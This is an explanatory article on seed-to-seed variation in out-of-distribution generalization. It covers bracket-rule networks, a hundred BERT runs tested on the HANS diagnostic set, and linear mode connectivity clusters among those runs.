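# Seed-to-Seed Variation in Out-of-Distribution Generalization Among Equally Accurate Networks

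## What a random seed changes and what equal accuracy leaves open

A random seed is the number that determines the random draws a training program makes, such as those that set a neural network's starting weights and shuffle its training examples. Two networks that differ only in their seed usually score almost the same on an ordinary test, but they can behave very differently on other kinds of input. Researchers study this effect by training many such networks, including a hundred copies of the language model BERT, and comparing the results.

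Suppose a network must label strings of brackets True or False. Every True string in its training data is properly nested, like "(())" or "()()", and every False string has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like "(()". One rule that fits these data is to answer True whenever the two numbers are equal. Another is to check the nesting, which requires that the numbers be equal and that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones when the string is read from left to right. Both rules label every training string correctly and score 100% on new strings of the same two kinds. They differ only on strings that have equal counts but are not properly nested, such as ")(". Of the sixteen strings of four brackets, ten have unequal counts and two are properly nested. The rules give different answers for the other four, none of which could occur in the training data.

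Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks on this task in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, and the networks did not all learn the same rule.

### Where chance enters training

A network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, its weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves them in small steps. At each step the program takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors on the batch. It then works out how the loss would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

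wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ; Bₜ, mₜ),

where wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, Bₜ for the batch, ∇L for the list of slopes of the loss (the gradient), η for the step size and mₜ for any random disturbance that the method adds on purpose. Chance can come in through the starting weights w₀, the batches, the disturbances, and the arithmetic itself.

Training from scratch starts every weight at random. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing network on a new task, randomizes far fewer. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) used a version of BERT with about 340 million weights, of which only a new output layer of 2,048 weights, or 0.0006%, started at random. They combined each of 25 random settings of that layer with each of 25 orders of the training examples. On a small paraphrase dataset, the validation score had a standard deviation of 0.061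 over all 625 runs (a run is one complete training of a network with one seed). When either the layer's initial setting or the order was held fixed, the standard deviation was still about 0.058. Part of that spread comes from runs that failed to learn the task at all, so it overstates how much successful runs differ.

The seed can also matter when every run starts from the same weights. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model from identical weights with six seeds. The six runs' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out audiobook speech, which resembled the training data, but spanned 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The seed could affect training only through the order of the examples and through dropout, which switches off a random part of the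 network at each step. When they disabled dropout, at least 78% of the seed-to-seed standard deviation remained on each of the four fairness measures they checked. Order is therefore probably the main cause, but they did not force the hardware to behave deterministically, so hardware nondeterminism may also have contributed.

Hardware can affect training results because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ comes to 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 comes to 1. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from one run to the next. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation of a widely used training library, warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across platforms or software versions, and lists several fast attention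 routines whose gradient computation is nondeterministic by default. Seeds do not control this variation, and switching it off, where the software allows it, slows training. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that with every other source of chance fixed, repeated runs on an ordinary processor made identical predictions, while on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps.

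Which sources of randomness a seed controls also depends on the code. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of image-and-text models, the seed controlled the starting weights and dropout but not the data shuffling, so all three runs in each group used the examples in the same order. A spread "over seeds" may therefore unintentionally leave out an entire source of variation.

Ordinary test accuracy varies by about the same amount whichever source of chance is responsible. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source, varying that source alone. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points for starting weights, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) and 0.22 for GPU arithmetic. If the four effects were independent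 and additive, varying all of them together would give about 0.47, but Summers and Dinneen measured 0.26. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did, though these are rough estimates from five models per condition.

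This happens because training is unstable. Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number permits and left everything else the same. After three passes through the data, one copy had 41% accuracy and the other 31%, though both finished near 90%. Over many runs, this one-bit change produced roughly as much variation as fully varying any one source of randomness. Any source that affects the weights therefore causes about the same divergence, and a second source adds little.

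Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found the same sensitivity in a cleaner experiment. They copied a network partway through training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and then trained both on identical batches. Early in training, changing one weight was enough to make the copies diverge, but the effect shrank quickly when the change came later. Summers and Dinneen still saw nearly the full spread in accuracy when they introduced randomness only after the first 50 of 500 passes. The results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen's randomness continued to the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues changed the weights only once. Kwok and colleagues also found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialized ones, but stability varied considerably between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes reduced it.

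These measurements mostly concern ordinary test performance or distance between weights. There is less evidence about behavior on unfamiliar inputs, but Li and colleagues compared starting weights with data order in their bracket networks and found that the two also influenced this behavior about equally.

### What an accuracy score leaves open

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different source. In the bracket task, strings with equal counts and faulty nesting form an especially useful OOD set because the two rules give opposite answers on every string. Researchers call such a set a diagnostic set when it tests the intended rule against a heuristic, meaning a shallow rule that is right on most training examples but wrong in general. With the nesting rule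 as the standard, a network that counts scores 0% on the diagnostic set and one that checks nesting scores 100%. The experimenter chooses that standard, and nothing in the training data shows that counting is wrong.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this situation its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They consider a whole pipeline that searches a class of predictors for one with low average loss on the training data, then checks it on held-out data from the same source. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similarly low loss on that source. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has a whole space of solutions. Underspecification is a problem only when the predictors behave differently on data from other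 sources, because neither training nor the held-out check gives any reason to prefer the one the user wanted.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older explanation of OOD failure, in which the wrong rule scores better than the right one on the training data. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis in the training images, so a predictor that ignored them would have scored worse. This kind of problem should give every run the same defect, whereas underspecification should give it to only some runs. Retraining with new seeds is therefore a test for underspecification. A uniform drop in OOD accuracy points to the data and a wide spread among runs points to underspecification, though both can occur together.

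Equally accurate networks can therefore have different strategies, where a network's strategy is the rule that describes its outputs on all inputs, including OOD ones. They can differ even within the distribution. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers were each about 90% accurate, but any two of them disagreed on more than 10% of the test images.

Networks with the same strategy can also differ in mechanism, the internal computation that produces their outputs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used the task of deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. This can be done by sorting the list and comparing it with 1, 2, …, 10, or by looking for duplicates. Sun and Toneva wrote six such procedures directly into networks and generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. They scored how interchangeable the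 networks' internal representations were on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding. The experiment shows that several mechanisms can perform the same task, but because people designed these networks, it doesn't show how often training would produce each mechanism.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained to add numbers modulo 59, like hours on a clock face with 59 positions. The networks place each number on a circle. In the "Clock" algorithm, a network adds the two numbers' angles. In the "Pizza" algorithm, it averages the two points and finds which slice of the circle contains their midpoint. Pizza can be recognized because the correct answer's score shrinks when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, which puts the midpoint close to the center,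 where all the slices meet. Zhong and colleagues found both patterns, depending on the architecture, the settings and the starting weights.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reexamined networks from that study and disagreed with its conclusion. They grouped the neurons that respond to the same frequency and analyzed each group as a unit. The inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same flat disc in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza network, and they concluded that both use one algorithm. The output scores still differ, but whether that difference counts as a different mechanism depends on how coarse a description one accepts. A claim that two runs compute differently means little without a stated level of description and a measurement at that level.

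Behavioral tests cannot distinguish two systems that agree on every input. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two systems with identical input-output statistics, one with feedback loops and one without. Recording from a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct system after about 17 trials.

### From one seed to a distribution

Write A for the training procedure, including the architecture, the settings and the code, D for the training data and s for the seed. One run then yields the network

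f = A(D, s).

On nondeterministic hardware, s must also include the rounding noise, which nobody can set by hand. If A and D are fixed and s is drawn at random, the network is random too, and so are its strategy and mechanism. Let p(k) be the probability that A(D, s) has strategy k, and q(m) the probability that it has mechanism m. If mechanisms are described in enough detail to determine the outputs, p(k) is the sum of q(m) over all mechanisms that yield strategy k.

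Suppose 70% of seeds give networks that count brackets and 30% give networks that check nesting, with 20% of all seeds using one mechanism to check nesting and 10% using another. Someone who sees only the networks' outputs can estimate the 30% from enough runs, but not how it divides between the two mechanisms.

This notation includes how likely each outcome is, which the definition of underspecification leaves out. D'Amour and colleagues describe the pipeline as returning an arbitrary member of the set of good predictors, but "arbitrary" need not mean "equally likely". A procedure that could return either bracket rule but returns the counting rule in 999 of 1,000 runs is underspecified in their sense, yet predictable for most purposes. Whether a real training procedure has a stable and knowable distribution over strategies and mechanisms is a separate, empirical question, which can have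 a good answer for strategies but not for mechanisms, or the reverse.

The hardest prediction is which strategy a single network will have, given its seed s. On deterministic hardware, training and testing the network always shows which strategy it has, so a prediction is useful only if it comes sooner or needs less than full training and testing. It might use the initial weights, the early part of training, or the trained network's internal activations on familiar inputs. The sensitivity to one-bit changes suggests that this will be hard but doesn't rule it out, since two networks can end up with very different weights and still both count brackets. In the BERT experiments of Dodge and colleagues, one random initialization of the output layer ranked first on two of the four tasks, second on another and third on the last. This hints at some regularity in accuracy, but it doesn't show whether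 the rule a network follows is also predictable.

Predicting frequencies is less demanding than predicting the result of a single run. It means predicting what share of runs will produce a network that counts and what share will produce one that checks nesting. We could know these frequencies without being able to predict which seed gives which result, just as we know the odds for a die but can't predict the next throw. The frequencies are specific to a particular A and D, so they may change if the network depth or the training data changes. A predictor that was accurate for single runs and took little compute would also give the frequencies, because it could be applied to many seeds.

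At a minimum, we would want a list of the strategies that have an appreciable probability of occurring. Even this would be useful, because someone who knows that a network might only count brackets can test it with ")(". They couldn't choose a test string this way for a rule that nobody has thought of.

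## One hundred BERT models tested on syntax

In natural language inference, a network reads a premise and a hypothesis and answers "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". If the premise is that someone lives in a town and the hypothesis is that they have a house there, the answer is "neutral", because they may or may not have one. A standard training set, MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), contains 392,702 pairs.

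McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, hypothesized three heuristics that a network might learn from such data and built a diagnostic set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to detect them. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis that uses only the premise's words, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would wrongly entail "The doctor paid the actor". Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". Each heuristic after the first is a special case of the one before it.

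HANS has thirty kinds of sentence pair, ten for each heuristic, with 1,000 computer-generated pairs of each kind. Each heuristic predicts entailment, which is right for five of its ten kinds and wrong for the other five. Contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in these sentences, so both count as "non-entailment". A network that always follows the heuristics scores 100% on the entailed half and 0% on the non-entailed half. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves, so the heuristics probably don't explain their mistakes.

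Training on MNLI does little to discourage these heuristics. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found 2,158 training pairs on which lexical overlap gives the right answer and 261 on which it fails. About half of the 261 are pairs like "I don't care" and "I care", which a network could get right from the negation alone. The 261 pairs make up 0.07% of the training set, so a network that always followed the heuristic would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy on new data of the same kind, too little for an ordinary test to detect reliably.

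### The hundred runs

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, pretrained to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it on MNLI 100 times. Each run started with the same pretrained weights and a new output layer for MNLI's three labels, and made three passes through the data. The runs differed only in the starting weights of that layer and the order of the training examples.

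Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the 9,815 sentence pairs of MNLI's development set, which served as the in-distribution test. On average, any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on at most about 73%. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 sentence pairs, and all were wrong on 526.

The runs also behaved alike on much of HANS. Where the heuristics give the right answer, every run averaged at least 93% across the five kinds of pair for each heuristic. Where they give the wrong answer, every run did badly for the subsequence heuristic, with accuracies from 1% to 14%, and for the constituent heuristic, with accuracies from 3% to 24%. Accuracy varied most on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. Within each heuristic, accuracy varied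 much more on some kinds of sentence than on others, as these nine of the fifteen non-entailed kinds show.

| Heuristic and kind of sentence | Premise | Hypothesis (does not follow) | Accuracy, lowest to highest | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0–66% | 19% | 17 |
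| Lexical overlap: prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4–76% | 41% | 18 |
| Lexical overlap: relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9–67% | 33% | 14 |
| Lexical overlap: conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12–72% | 45% | 15 |
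| Lexical overlap: passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0–4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence: phrase after the subject | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 0–35% | 12% | 7 |
| Constituent: clause after "unless" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 14–70% | 41% | 12 |
| Constituent: clause after "said" | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 2–42% | 17% | 8 |
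| Constituent: main clause beside "unless" | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0–3% | 0% | 1 |

Detecting a swapped subject and object takes only elementary grammar. One run caught the swap 66% of the time in active sentences, and another almost never did. No run scored above 4% on passives where the hypothesis doesn't follow, so even the best run hadn't learned a general rule about who does what to whom. All 100 runs scored at least 99% on passives where the hypothesis does follow. They answered "entailment" for nearly all passives, whether or not it was correct.

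BERT's strategies are less clear-cut than the two bracket rules. None of the 100 runs followed the heuristics completely or came close to following the correct rules. The runs differed in how often and in which constructions they departed from the heuristics.

A single run can therefore misrepresent the training procedure. The BERT model in the original HANS study scored 0% on subject-object swaps, and McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen took this as evidence that MNLI doesn't make clear how subjects and objects affect inference. The later runs averaged 19% on the same sentences, and the first result was at the bottom of the range.

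### Whether the spread is noise

A finite test always has some sampling error. Suppose every network had the same 19% chance of getting each swapped pair right, independently of the other pairs. Accuracy on 1,000 pairs would then have a standard deviation of

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 17 points, about fourteen times as large. Sampling error of this kind would account for only about 0.5% of the variance.

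This calculation assumes that a network's answers to different pairs are independent, which is doubtful when one template generated all of them. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, worked out how much this matters. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a network answers example i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Over many seeds, the variance of accuracy on N examples is

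Var(Acc) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ).

The first sum is the variance that would remain if each answer changed from seed to seed independently of the others. The second comes from examples whose answers tend to change together. For ten BERT runs, the standard deviation on all of HANS was 1.51 points, and the first sum alone would have given 0.10. On MNLI the corresponding figures were 0.24 and 0.18. More than 99% of the variance on HANS therefore came from answers that changed together. (The total is far below 17 points because it averages over all thirty kinds of pair, many of which hardly vary.)

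The spread is clearly not sampling noise, but the correlation affects how to interpret its size. If any two swapped pairs were equally correlated across seeds, a correlation of about 0.19 would be enough to produce the 17 points, and accuracy would vary about as much as on a test of five unrelated sentences. A single change in how a network treats one template can shift hundreds of answers, so two runs that are 60 points apart on swapped pairs may differ in only one respect. Zhou and colleagues blame the lack of variety in such test sets and recommend that researchers report the two sums separately.

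During a single run, accuracy on HANS went up and down while accuracy on MNLI stayed steady, so the final HANS score might depend on when training stopped. To check this, the researchers used 80% of HANS to choose the best checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) from each run, then tested it on the other 20%. Mean accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 61.6% when they chose checkpoints by MNLI accuracy. The standard deviation barely changed, from 1.57 to 1.51 points, so stopping time doesn't explain most of the difference between seeds.

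It is less clear why accuracy varies between networks on some kinds of sentence but not others. The wide spread on some kinds indicates underspecification, while under D'Amour and colleagues' test the uniform failures would count as a problem with the data. But MNLI contains exceptions to all three heuristics, so a network that handled the exceptions correctly would score slightly better in training. The uniform failures look more like the product of an underspecified training procedure that gives nearly the same result every time.

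The number of exceptions might explain part of the difference. Of the training pairs that fit only the lexical overlap heuristic, 18% contradict it, compared with about 5% for each of the two narrower heuristics when the counts are separated in the same way. Perhaps 18% is enough to pull some runs away from the heuristic, while 5% is too few to pull any. But many of the lexical overlap exceptions are the easy negation pairs, and the gap might disappear without them. The counts also can't explain why every run failed on passives.

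### Earlier experiments on artificial tasks

Two studies from 2018 had already found large seed effects in small recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 networks to replace each input symbol with three symbols from that symbol's own set. The training inputs had five to ten symbols, with no repeats. All 50 networks scored above 99.7% on new inputs of the same kind, but between 0.15% and 97.6% on inputs of 11 to 15 symbols.

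The network that scored best on long inputs scored worst of all 50 on inputs with repeated symbols, at 45.7%. Across all runs, the correlation between the two scores was −0.71. A run that generalizes well to one kind of input may therefore do badly on another, so a single OOD test is not enough to rank seeds from good to bad.

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, trained networks to apply eight lookup tables to three-bit strings, both individually and one after another. They tested the networks on inputs withheld from training for each combination of tables. They report training 50,000 networks, though McCoy and colleagues give the figure as 5,000. About 2% of the networks scored above 80%, and the average score was just under 20%.

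To test whether the starting weights were responsible, Liška and colleagues retrained the network 1,000 times from the starting weights of one of the best runs and 1,000 times from those of one of the worst. The chance of success was about the same from both. They concluded that the order of the tasks and weight updates during training decided the outcome. In the bracket networks of Li and colleagues, by contrast, starting weights and data order mattered about equally.

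Seed effects this large also appeared in the BERT experiment, which used an ordinary training set that nobody had designed to be ambiguous and held nearly all the starting weights fixed. The two groups above, and McCoy in an earlier study of grammatical rules, had designed their training data to leave out the informative inputs, so their results left open whether such effects occur only in artificial tasks.

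### Other models and other seeds

Zhou and colleagues trained eight models ten times each and tested them on fifteen datasets. After adjustment for the size of each test set, the six pretrained models of BERT's general type varied between 7 and 18 times as much on HANS as on MNLI. On a test of numerical reasoning, one of them varied 27 times as much. Results were much more stable on test sets drawn from natural sentences. Low variation among seeds does not show that a model has learned the right rule. An older network called ESIM varied slightly less on HANS than on MNLI, probably because it almost always fails on the non-entailed pairs, where McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had measured accuracies near zero.

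McCoy and colleagues expected their runs to differ even more if the pretraining had varied too. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained BERT from scratch with 25 different seeds and fine-tuned each result five times on MNLI. Two runs from the same pretrained network agreed on 88.3% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, while two from different pretrained networks agreed on 81.9%. On MNLI the drop was smaller, from 93.6% to 90.1%. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. The expectation was right, at least as measured by agreement, so the 100 runs that share one pretrained BERT understate how much the whole procedure can vary.

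In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether differences in OOD accuracy correlate with differences inside the networks. They recorded the activations of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models on ordinary MNLI sentences and used three standard distance measures to compare them. For one of these, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, they rotated one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference.

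They took the run with the best accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs as a reference, and checked whether runs with more distant activations also differed more from it in accuracy. The correlation was moderate. Averaged over BERT's twelve layers, the rank correlation was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the distance measure (1 would mean identical rankings). Activations on familiar sentences therefore contain some information about behavior on unfamiliar ones. But the method needs a reference run whose HANS score is already known, so it doesn't predict that behavior from ID data alone. The distance between two networks' activations also doesn't identify the mechanism that either network uses.

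The method did much worse on a second population. Ding and colleagues took ten smaller BERT models with different pretraining seeds, fine-tuned each with ten seeds, and tested the resulting 100 networks on antonyms and numerical reasoning instead of HANS. The average correlations were 0.20 to 0.24 for antonyms and 0.03 to 0.12 for numerical reasoning. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little for the measures to detect, or that it is harder to account for two kinds of seed at once. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the model size and the tests changed along with the seeds.

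RoBERTa is a 2019 model with nearly the same design as BERT and about ten times as much pretraining data. In the master's thesis *Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability*, Diender (2023) compared thirty RoBERTa runs with the hundred BERT runs. RoBERTa did better on OOD data and relied less on the heuristics, but it appeared to be more sensitive to the seed. Zhou and colleagues' results agree for the smaller versions of the two models, where relative variation on HANS was 15 times that on MNLI for RoBERTa and 11 times for BERT. For the larger versions, however, it was 10 times for RoBERTa and 18 times for BERT. More pretraining data seems to have improved average performance without reliably making the runs more alike.

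All of these experiments used model designs from 2019 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current language models would do on HANS. The lasting result is the size of the seed effect among networks that scored about the same on an ordinary test.

### An untested explanation

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, settings of the weights where any small change increases the loss. If training is equally likely to reach many of these minima, small differences in the starting weights or data order could determine which one a run reaches. To reduce this variation, they propose using models with stronger built-in biases toward particular rules or training on data that cover more constructions.

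Some evidence supports the second remedy. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, none of them from HANS itself, and found that BERT then did very well on HANS, so it had been capable of learning these constructions. Its MNLI accuracy also rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. However, the improvement didn't always carry over to kinds of pair that they left out of training. When they withheld the entailed passives, BERT scored 0% on them. It had still seen many non-entailed passives, and had probably learned another heuristic, which was to answer "non-entailment" to every passive.

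The explanation is a conjecture, because McCoy and colleagues measured only the networks' answers, not the loss around or between the trained networks. If "equally attractive" means that every rule is equally likely, the results also seem to conflict with it, since all 100 runs failed on passives and none mastered lexical overlap. At most, the training procedure is equally likely to reach any of a limited range of partly wrong solutions.

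The results would also fit a single wide valley of low loss in which behavior on HANS changes gradually. Exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic are so rare in MNLI that the loss might hardly differ between a network that scores 5% on the non-entailed pairs and one that scores 55%. If two runs are in separate minima, the loss should be higher at the weights halfway between them, whereas in a single valley it could stay low. Accuracy scores can't be used to test this, but McCoy and colleagues released the weights of all 100 networks, and other researchers later used them to measure the loss along paths between runs.

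## Loss basins among the hundred BERT models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested whether the hundred BERT runs ended in one valley of low loss or several by measuring the loss along straight lines between their weights. The loss stayed low all the way between some runs but rose in the middle between others. These rises divided the runs into a group of 88 and a group of 12, and the smaller group did much worse on the lexical overlap pairs in HANS.

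### Measuring the loss between two networks

Two networks of the same design have the same list of weights, so it is possible to average them weight by weight. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two trained networks and α is a number between 0 and 1, then

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

is a third network that nobody trained. As α falls from 1 to 0, θ_α moves in a straight line from A to B, which is why researchers call this linear interpolation. A network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so the average of two good networks can be useless.

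The barrier height is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the matching average of the losses at its two ends:

BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − (αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B))].

The definition comes from *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, by Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021). The bracket is zero at both ends of the line, so the height is never negative. Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the height is close to zero. That term comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, by Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), who measured the error rate instead of the loss and counted any rise below two percentage points as zero.

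Barrier height can miss a bump. Suppose the losses at five equally spaced points on the line are 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. Everything between the ends is lower than the ends, so the barrier height is 0, although a ridge separates two low points. On the shorter segment from the second point to the fourth, the loss starts at 0.30, rises to 0.45 and returns to 0.30, so the barrier height of that segment is 0.15. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier height of any segment of the line:

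CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over γ and β of BH(γθ_A + (1 − γ)θ_B, βθ_A + (1 − β)θ_B),

where γ and β also lie between 0 and 1. In the example the convexity gap is 0.15. Real networks can show milder versions of this shape. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, interpolated between wide image classifiers whose neurons they had first matched up. Accuracy rose by about 0.2 percentage points near each end before it fell toward the middle.

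To say what a basin is, Juneja and colleagues relaxed the usual definition of convexity. A convex set S of weight settings is an ε-convex basin if, for any settings w₁, …, wₖ in S and any non-negative coefficients α₁, …, αₖ that add up to 1,

L(Σ αᵢwᵢ) ≤ ε + Σ αᵢL(wᵢ).

With ε = 0, the loss of a mixture never exceeds the same mixture of the losses. A positive ε allows small bumps in the loss. Any two networks in such a basin have a convexity gap of at most ε, because every segment of the line between them stays inside S and the inequality with k = 2 limits the barrier height on each segment to ε.

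Three networks can have low loss along all three lines between them but higher loss in the middle of the triangle. Juneja and colleagues mapped the loss across such triangles and found a central hill even among runs of the same kind, though it was largest when the triangle mixed runs that did well on HANS with runs that did badly. The basins in their results are therefore groups of runs with small pairwise gaps, which is a weaker condition than the formal definition requires.

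### A group of 88 and a group of 12

For each of the 4,950 pairs of runs, Juneja and colleagues computed the loss at steps of one tenth along the line between them, using 512 random examples from the MNLI development set. They then applied spectral clustering to the convexity gaps. This method treats the runs as a network with stronger links where the gaps are smaller, repositions the runs so that strongly linked ones lie close together, and divides them into groups. The procedure used no HANS examples. Repeating it with only 256 MNLI examples put every run in the same group as before.

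The 12 runs in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the best of them scored about 16%. The other 88 averaged 30.1%, with a standard deviation of 11.0 points.

By these figures, cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in lexical overlap accuracy across seeds. The variance between clusters is 0.88 × 0.12 × (30.1 − 9.6)² ≈ 44, and the variance within them is 0.88 × 11.0² + 0.12 × 3.3² ≈ 108. Nearly all the variance within clusters is among the 88 runs of the larger one, which a division into two basins can't explain.

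A run's position relative to the clusters is somewhat more informative than membership alone. Runs in the larger cluster that lay near the boundary behaved a little more like those in the smaller one. Juneja and colleagues found that the difference between a run's distances from the two cluster centers correlated with its lexical overlap accuracy. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.65 with 256 examples and was stronger with 512, so this difference accounts for more than 40% of the variance in accuracy. The runs do not all lie in a single valley, but gradual variation within a valley seems to matter at least as much as which valley a run is in.

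The loss on HANS behaved differently from the loss on MNLI. On the lines between low-scoring runs, the HANS loss fell well below its value at either end. Their basin therefore contains networks with lower HANS loss than the trained ones, although accuracy on HANS didn't consistently rise as the loss fell.

### Whether the clusters are strategies

The pattern was reversed on the non-entailed constituent pairs, where the runs in the smaller cluster tended to do better. A network can apply the lexical overlap heuristic just by comparing two sets of words, but it has to recognize grammatical units to apply the constituent heuristic. Juneja and colleagues infer that the larger cluster is "syntax-aware", meaning that its runs have learned about grammatical units and wrongly treat them as entailed. They call the smaller cluster "syntax-unaware" and compare its behavior to that of a bag-of-words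 model, which ignores word order.

Two further results support this reading. Runs that avoided the constituent heuristic tended to have lower MNLI accuracy, so they had probably learned less about syntax rather than found a better rule. Cluster membership was also a poor predictor of accuracy on the subsequence pairs, so Juneja and colleagues rejected the idea that the clusters differ in their use of word position, which the subsequence heuristic depends on.

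But a pure bag-of-words rule can't be the whole explanation. Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, so a network that checked only for shared words would answer "entailment" every time and score 0% on the constituent pairs too. A network that ignores word order could still learn that words like "unless" make entailment less likely. Several kinds of constituent pair contain such a word, which might explain the reversal, but Juneja and colleagues didn't test this. The label "syntax-aware" is also relative, since runs in the larger cluster still got about 70% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs wrong.

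### Duplicate questions and grammatical sentences

Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned another hundred BERT models on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to classify whether two questions have the same meaning. They used PAWS-QQP as a diagnostic set, in which reordering a question's words can change its meaning. The models again formed two clusters, and the smaller one did worse on PAWS-QQP.

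They also fine-tuned 48 models on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). The task is to recognize sentences that linguists judge unacceptable, such as "Betsy buttered at the toast". The OOD test sentences come from different linguistics papers than the training sentences. Every substantial convexity gap involved the same run, which scored higher on the OOD test than the other 47.

| Task and test | Measure | Larger cluster: mean (standard deviation) | Smaller cluster: mean (standard deviation) |
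|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ID | Accuracy | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap | Accuracy | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |
| QQP, ID | F1 score | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| PAWS-QQP | F1 score | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
| CoLA, ID | Matthews correlation | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one run) |
| CoLA, OOD | Matthews correlation | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one run) |

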